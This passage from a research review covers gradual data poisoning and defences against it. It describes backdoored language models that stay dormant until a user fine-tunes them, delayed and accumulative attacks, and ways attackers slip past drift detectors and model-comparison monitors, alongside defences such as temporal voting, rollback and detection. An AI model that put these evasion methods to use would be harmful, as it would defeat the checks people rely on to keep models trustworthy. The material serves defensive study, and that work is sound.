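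An attacker who knows about the comparison with older models can try to avoid detection by keeping the disagreement small. When Zhu and colleagues added this constraint to the attack, the drop caused by the trigger shrank from 30 points to 5 at the strictest setting.

In federated learning, the server can also check each device's history. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a method that predicts a device's next update from its past ones and flags the device if its updates repeatedly differ from the predictions. This could reveal a long preparation if the same device takes part many times. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) monitors the loss that each device reports. In its experiment, abrupt spikes in loss exposed the malicious device, but an attacker preparing an accumulative attack would have good reason to report normal losses.

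Checking the model can also reveal more than checking the data. The restrained poison that Hu and colleagues used on simulated robots was hard to distinguish from clean records, but they do not claim that the resulting models were equally hard to distinguish from clean models.

### When the victim supplies the trigger

In more recent attacks, the victim's own clean training completes the attack. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, tampered with language models so that they behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them. The attacker did not know what data the user would choose, and prepared by simulating 50 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions. One model inserted an advertising phrase into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after a user fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. When it was fine-tuned instead on a different set of general instructions,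 the rate was 0.6%.

The choice of fine-tuning data mattered just as much in *All-in-One* (2026), although the attack was not designed to respond to fine-tuning. Within 100 updates on encyclopedia text, a hidden backdoor became active in 93% of tests. On programming exercises, it was active in 14% of tests after 200 updates and in none after 400.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a more reliable version of this attack for image models. When the victim retrained the whole model for a different kind of image, earlier methods often succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time, while the new method succeeded up to 97%. The attacker needs a small set of images from the same kind of task as the victim's, but not the victim's own images. Six of the seven defences tested either could not reliably remove the backdoor without seriously harming the model, or failed once the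 victim fine-tuned it. The seventh detected and removed the backdoor, but it works on only one family of models.

In these three cases the attacker supplies the tampered model, so none of them proves that poisoned data alone could prepare a model for an unknown future batch. The same is true of *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adds to the model a counter that activates a backdoor after a chosen number of triggers.

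*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) studies a setting closer to stream poisoning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks and the attacker puts data from a later task into an earlier one. The attack did the most damage when it poisoned the first of ten stages, which lowered accuracy on the last stage's data by 60 points. But the attacker has to know something about a task that the model won't encounter until much later.

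### Total time, visible time and time to respond

An accumulative attack can build up over many updates and do its damage in one, so a single figure for its duration is misleading. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the total duration, which Wang and Feizi call the attack duration, was 1,000 updates. The visible duration, during which the monitor showed clear signs of trouble, was one update. If the model was already in use, there was no time to respond between the alarm and the damage taking effect.

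Suppose that an attacker prepares the spam filter for 40 nights and triggers the collapse on night 41. The engineers' time to respond depends on what they check and when:

| Check | First alarm | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, after the new filter goes live | After the update on night 41 | None |
| Accuracy, before the new filter goes live | After the update on night 41 | Until the engineers release it |
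| Comparison with an old version that detects the preparation on night 10 | Night 10 | 31 nights |

The attack is the same in every row. Delaying deployment gives the engineers time to respond but doesn't make the attack visible any sooner. The comparison with an old version makes it visible for 31 nights. If the engineers notice only the collapse and roll back by one night, they restore a filter that the attack had already prepared, and the same trigger could break it again.

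A short attack can also leave the defender a long time to respond. In *Catastrophic Learning*, the attacker can finish during the first stage, nine stages before the damage appears. The defender can use that time to find the poison by inspecting the training data, but loses it by waiting for accuracy on the last task to fall.

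## How can defenders use time against an attacker?

The longer an attacker has to keep poisoning the data, the more time engineers have to notice. Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples, but fake accounts make extra samples easy to add, so Wang and Feizi proposed a limit on the attack's duration instead. They call a learner robust for a duration of τ periods on a given input if no attack lasting τ periods or less can change its answer, however many samples the attacker adds or removes.

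### Letting old models vote

The temporal aggregation defence sorts the data by date into periods, such as months. At the end of each period, the defender trains a new model on data from the last n periods, and the k most recent models vote on every answer. Each model has to be trained from scratch, because if it continued from the previous model's parameters, as the imaginary spam filter does, poison from one night would affect every later model.

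The guarantee comes from counting votes. An attack lasting τ periods can affect only the models that trained on at least one of those periods, which is at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. In the worst case, they all vote for the attacker's answer. If the original answer would still win wherever the attack falls in the timeline, no attack of that length can succeed.

If 25 models each train on a different period and all give the same answer, an attack lasting 12 periods can change at most 12 votes, so the original answer still wins 13 to 12. An attack lasting 13 periods could change 13 votes and win. If only 20 models agree and the other five already favour the attacker's answer, each changed vote closes the gap by two, and the guarantee may cover attacks of only up to seven periods.

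Models that train on several periods weaken the guarantee, because each poisoned period then reaches several voters. For a unanimous vote of 25 models:

| Periods of data per model | Longest attack that is certain to fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 periods |
| 3 | 10 periods |
| 6 | 7 periods |
| 12 | 1 period |

The defender can repeat this count for every input. If the stored data may already contain poison, the count is the minimum length of a past attack that could have changed the current answer.

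Bose and colleagues point out that the attacker in this model poisons a data set all at once and does not react to the learner. But the count doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the poison, so it also applies to an attacker who adapts within the permitted periods. It fails if the poisoned model changes what honest users send later, because those later periods are no longer clean. It also doesn't help against an attacker who poisons every period.

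### What the vote costs

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months, from 2012 to 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. They reserved the first 36 months for training and tested on the 91,329 headlines from the other 35, with a new model each month.

A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and a vote of 24 monthly models was nearly as accurate. For what Wang and Feizi describe as a sizable share of headlines, the vote guaranteed the right answer against attacks that lasted up to six to nine months, or that began up to eight to eleven months before data collection ended. That share can't be much more than half, because a headline counts only if the vote is correct without an attack. The upper ends of these ranges are close to the limit for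 24 votes, which is 11 or 12 months, depending on the rule for ties.

Training a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month lowered its overall accuracy by only about one point, but the effect varied widely by category. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news and rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel. World news changes quickly, so old headlines mislead the model, whereas travel changes slowly, so the extra data helps. Voters trained on old data are also misled on fast-changing subjects.

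Voting also slows the filter's response to legitimate changes. If all 25 models treat a certain newsletter as spam and users begin to welcome it, the filter needs 13 new models before it accepts the newsletter. That takes about two weeks if models are trained nightly and more than a year if they are trained monthly. A successful attack wears off slowly for the same reason. After 13 poisoned periods, the poisoned models keep their majority for another 12 clean periods, unless the defender removes them.

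The defense takes a modest amount of computation, since the defender trains only one new model per period. Running 25 models on every input could take a lot, but the models can share most of their parts. In the headline test, one existing language model turned each headline into a list of numbers, and only the small final classifier differed between models. Poison in the shared part would reach every vote, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

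### The guarantee needs honest dates

Wang and Feizi assume that every poisoned sample must carry a date from within the time of the attack. The attacker can still block a genuine sample and resubmit it later, but the attack's duration then includes both dates.

A company that records when each user report arrives can rely on this assumption. Copying publication dates from other websites is less safe, because a site's owner may be able to backdate a page, and backdated poison could reach all 25 models in one afternoon. The lapsed domain names that Carlini and colleagues studied create a similar risk. If a developer dates each picture by the age of the list containing its address, a picture that an attacker swapped in yesterday looks years old. Dating samples by when the developer first collected them avoids both problems, although a newly collected archive then counts as a single period.

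### Longer attacks are easier to catch

Voting among models forces an attacker to keep going for longer, which makes detection more likely. Suppose that the spam filter takes a majority vote of 25 nightly models, that 20 false reports are enough to turn one of them, and that an inspector has a 1% chance of recognising each false report. If the filter used only one nightly model, the attacker would need 20 reports and would have an 82% chance of escaping notice. To turn a majority of the 25, the attacker needs 260 reports over 13 nights, and the chance of escaping notice falls to 7%. If the inspector confirms an attack on the fifth night, the engineers can remove the five suspect models and let the other 20 decide.

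This pressure on the attacker depends on each extra period requiring extra poison. Here it does, because every model starts from scratch and the attacker has to poison each one separately. A learner that never forgets doesn't give this protection, because the attacker can spread the same amount of poison over more periods and leave less statistical evidence.

Defenders also have to detect the attack before the attacker wins the vote. If they learn of the false reports only from complaints 30 days later, the attacker can finish all 13 nights first. With weekly models, the attack would take about three months, which leaves time for the complaints to arrive, but honest change would take just as long. Wang and Feizi suggest that prolonging attacks would give detectors more data, though they did not test the two defences together.

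### Waiting before learning

A defender can also wait before training the model on new data, as Kloft and Laskov suggested for their anomaly detector. The delay helps only if the defender learns more about the data in the meantime, for example because a customer disputes a payment or a detector raises an alarm.

The wait therefore has to be longer than the detection delay. Suppose the filter receives 200 messages a day and holds each one for five days before training on it, so that 1,000 messages are waiting at any time. The CUSUM detector described earlier, with a threshold of 5, needs about 16 messages to detect a shift of 0.79σ, so the engineers can discard the poison before the filter trains on any of it. Detecting a shift of 0.05σ takes about 4,000 messages, or 20 days, and by then the filter has trained on 3,000 of them.

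Waiting before training on new data can make a model less accurate. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for slow labelling rather than for a security measure, but in both cases the model has to predict today's data after learning only from older data. On a stream of 39 million photographs, split into batches of 128, the model's accuracy was 20.2% without a delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches. The first ten batches of delay caused about half of this drop.

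On pictures of landmarks, the first ten batches of delay lowered performance by 7.9 points, and the next 90 lowered it by another 1.5. A defender who can accept a short delay on such a stream can therefore choose a long one with little further loss. On satellite images, where the data changes less over time, the first ten batches lowered performance by 2.8 points, and the loss grew more evenly after that. Using more computing power did not eliminate the loss from delay.

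Csaba and colleagues recovered some of the loss by retraining the model on old labelled samples that resembled the newest unlabelled ones. With a delay of ten batches, this recovered all of the loss on the landmarks, a third on the large photograph stream and almost none on a set of yearbook portraits. The method is attractive to a defender because the model still trains only on samples that have already passed the waiting period. An attacker could send new inputs to influence which old samples the model revisits, but those inputs would not change the old samples.

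### Returning to an earlier model

If poison has already reached the model, the defender can roll it back by restoring a copy, or checkpoint, saved before the attack. It is hard to know how far back to go, because an alarm sounds only once enough evidence has built up, which can be some time after the attack began. With CUSUM, the defender can roughly estimate the start as the last time the running total was zero before the alarm.

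Defenders need old checkpoints to recover from slow attacks. If a shift of 0.05σ takes 20 days to detect, an engineer who keeps only the last seven nightly models will find that all seven are poisoned. Keeping a few older copies, such as one for each past month, takes little storage.

Rollback also discards what the model has learned from honest data since the checkpoint. Suppose an attack has moved the filter's estimate of the average email length by 0.17σ, while honest emails have become longer by 0.3σ since the last clean checkpoint. The restored model's estimate is then less accurate than the poisoned one's. Engineers can correct this by retraining on the stored mail, but only if they can separate the clean messages from the poisoned ones.

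If a learner forgets quickly, stopping the poison and waiting may be enough. Rollback is more useful for learners with long memories and for backdoors that clean training doesn't remove.

There is little evidence that rollback works against poisoning. Wang and Feizi propose, but do not show, that attackers might have little to gain if defenders undo attacks soon after they succeed and use a defence that makes attacks take longer. An attacker might exploit rollback by sending obvious poison every week, so that the engineers keep restoring old models and the filter never adapts to new legitimate mail.

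### Averaging recent models

Wang and Chaudhuri propose averaging many recent models. The learner that tracks an average, with η = 0.01, gives an idea of how much this would help. If an attacker sends ten poisoned samples in a row, all pulling towards the same point, the latest model moves 9.6% of the way there. The average of the last 100 models moves only 0.5%, because 90 of them date from before the attack.

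But the displacement of this average keeps growing after the attack stops, as newer models replace the clean ones. It peaks at 6.2% about 93 samples later, when the latest model has already recovered to 3.8%. The total displacement over time is the same with or without averaging. The defence reduces the peak harm and spreads the harm over a longer time, which helps if the attacker needs a large effect on a particular day. It also delays the filter's response to honest change by about 50 samples.

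Voting protects against one badly damaged model better than averaging does. If one of 25 models moves by 1,000 units, the average moves by 40, but in a vote that model still counts only once.

A lower learning rate slows an attack too, and Bose and colleagues describe a way to choose it. They pick the learner's settings to minimise

(expected loss on clean data) + κ × (certified limit on the attacker's average harm),

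where κ sets how much the defender cares about robustness. The settings can include the learning rate, the regulariser and the amount of random noise in each update. An online learner doesn't know its future data, so they average this sum over many simulated data distributions. The result is a fixed compromise, which costs some accuracy even when nobody is attacking.

### A fast learner and a slow one

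Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tried to avoid a fixed compromise by running two classifiers side by side. One has a high learning rate and follows honest change quickly. The other has a low rate and hardly reacts to a burst of poison. The system combines their outputs:

output = λ × (fast classifier) + (1 − λ) × (slow classifier).

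After each update, the system measures the combined loss on a separate validation set and adjusts λ, the weight on the fast classifier, to reduce that loss. In a test on handwritten digits, the fast classifier had a learning rate of 0.1, the slow one had a rate of 0.0001, and the attacker supplied 17% of the data. Before the attack λ was 0.92, the highest value that Collinge and colleagues allowed. During the attack it fell gradually to 0.08, so the system relied mostly on the slow classifier and the poison did less damage. Once the fast classifier had recovered, λ returned to 0.92.

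Two averaging learners with the same rates show why this works and when it stops working. After 100 updates of steady poison, the fast learner has moved almost all the way to the attacker's target and the slow one 1% of the way. With λ at 0.08, their combination has moved about 9%. When clean data returns, the fast learner loses 90% of its displacement in 22 updates. But if the attack lasts for 10,000 updates, the slow learner moves 63% of the way and then needs about 23,000 clean updates to lose 90% of that displacement. The combination delays harm and speeds recovery after a short attack, but a long enough attack can poison both learners.

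The scheme also depends on its validation set, for which Collinge and colleagues used 200 clean samples. If honest data changes and the validation set doesn't, the fast classifier appears to get worse as it adapts, and the system shifts its weight to the outdated slow one. They mention using recent training samples instead, which would stay up to date but could contain the attacker's poison.

### A reference that stays still

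A detector that compares this week with last week can miss a change that grows a little every week. Suppose the average of the data rises by 0.001σ per sample, and the detector compares the latest 100 samples with the 100 before them. The two windows always differ by about 0.1σ, while two clean windows typically differ by 0.14σ by chance. If the detector instead compares the latest window with 100 samples saved before the attack, the gap reaches 0.95σ after 1,000 samples.

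Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes such detectors would miss even if unlimited data removed all sampling error. They assumed that the window of current data has a fixed length and moves forward one sample at a time.

| Reference data | Changes the detector misses |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one | patterns that repeat with exactly the window's length |
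| A frozen early window | the same patterns, but only if their average matches the frozen data |
| All past data | changes within the initial reference period, if later data stays at that period's average |

In simulations with streams of 1,000 samples, the detectors failed almost exactly where the theory predicted, with one exception. Combining detectors with different windows helps because the defender then misses only the changes that all of them miss.

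Engineers can also use a detector's blind spot deliberately, to ignore normal cycles. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. A detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly picked up the leak. But the one-week detector would detect data poisoning with the same weekly rhythm only when the poisoning started.

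A frozen reference becomes outdated as honest data changes. Zhu and colleagues compared the current model with an older one to find accumulative poisoning. They had to raise the detection threshold over time because the two models disagreed more and more even on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the threshold started at 0.5 and rose by 0.02 with every batch, so after 100 batches it would be five times as high. A slow attacker can also take advantage of the rising threshold. If the engineers replace the reference instead, they have to be sure that no attack is under way, or the poison becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

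Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their comparison can distinguish poison from unfamiliar clean data, using photographs of house numbers, which the model had not been trained to recognise. As they compared the current model with older and older versions, the disagreement grew more on poisoned images than on the house numbers. That is encouraging, but house numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and gradual change in clean data would be a harder test.

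### Is it drift or poison?

Legitimate changes in data can look the same as poisoning, so Korycki and Krawczyk argue that a drift detector has to examine the content of new data as well as its distance from the old. Sometimes telling the two apart takes information from outside the data, such as which accounts sent the reports or whether a shop really changed its newsletter.

One study tested five standard detectors, which determine when a classifier should adapt, on 12 data streams of one million to 9.6 million samples. The researchers mislabeled 5% to 25% of the samples. As that share rose, the classifiers adapted at the wrong times, and in many cases their accuracy approached that of random guessing.

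Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector held up much better, with no sharp fall in accuracy even at 25%. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data, gives less weight to extreme samples and ignores inputs that look corrupted. Its design assumes that poison is a small, intermittent part of the stream, while real drift becomes steadily more common. An attacker patient enough to imitate lasting drift would break that assumption.

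False drift can also waste the defender's time. If engineers pay experts to label unusual samples, an attacker can fill the queue with poison. Even if the experts recognise it, they have less time left to label samples from genuine drift.

Drift alarms are as unreliable for detecting added noise as they are for detecting flipped labels. In *Online AutoML*, one classifier raised 24 alarms while an attacker added noise to 40% of the training samples, but only one alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. Another classifier raised 13 alarms on clean data and none at the same level of noise, so a defender counting its alarms would have suspected the clean stream instead of the poisoned one.

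An attacker may also study the detector before acting. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that most drift detectors ignore this possibility, which leaves them open to manipulation. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019), Bhargava developed a defence for anomaly detectors that looks specifically for drift caused by poison, and found that it could reveal attacks but made the detectors less accurate.

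In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on a classifier paired with a drift detector. The classifier decides whether a program is malicious. The drift detector ranks new programs by how unusual they are, and human analysts inspect the top 500. A malicious program succeeds only if it passes as harmless and stays out of the top 500. In one of the two data sets, the analysts could inspect about one in 12 of the month's programs.

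The defender also adds the most unusual new programs to the training data, so that the classifier keeps up with change. An attacker can exploit this by adding a hidden trigger to harmless programs and uploading them. The analysts correctly label these programs as harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. In the same data set, 100 such programs were enough to get 87% to 100% of malicious programs with the trigger past the classifier.

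Fooling both systems was harder, and adding more poison sometimes made it less likely. Some of the drift detectors used an autoencoder, which compresses each program and then reconstructs it. When many poisoned programs resemble one another, the autoencoder has to space them out to distinguish them, which can push programs with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless group. In one test, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 doubled their average distance from that centre. A larger autoencoder, which had more room to separate the programs, did not show this effect on the same data.

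The poison in these tests entered in a single retraining. An attacker who uploaded a few programs each month might avoid crowding the autoencoder, but would have to get past the analysts every month.
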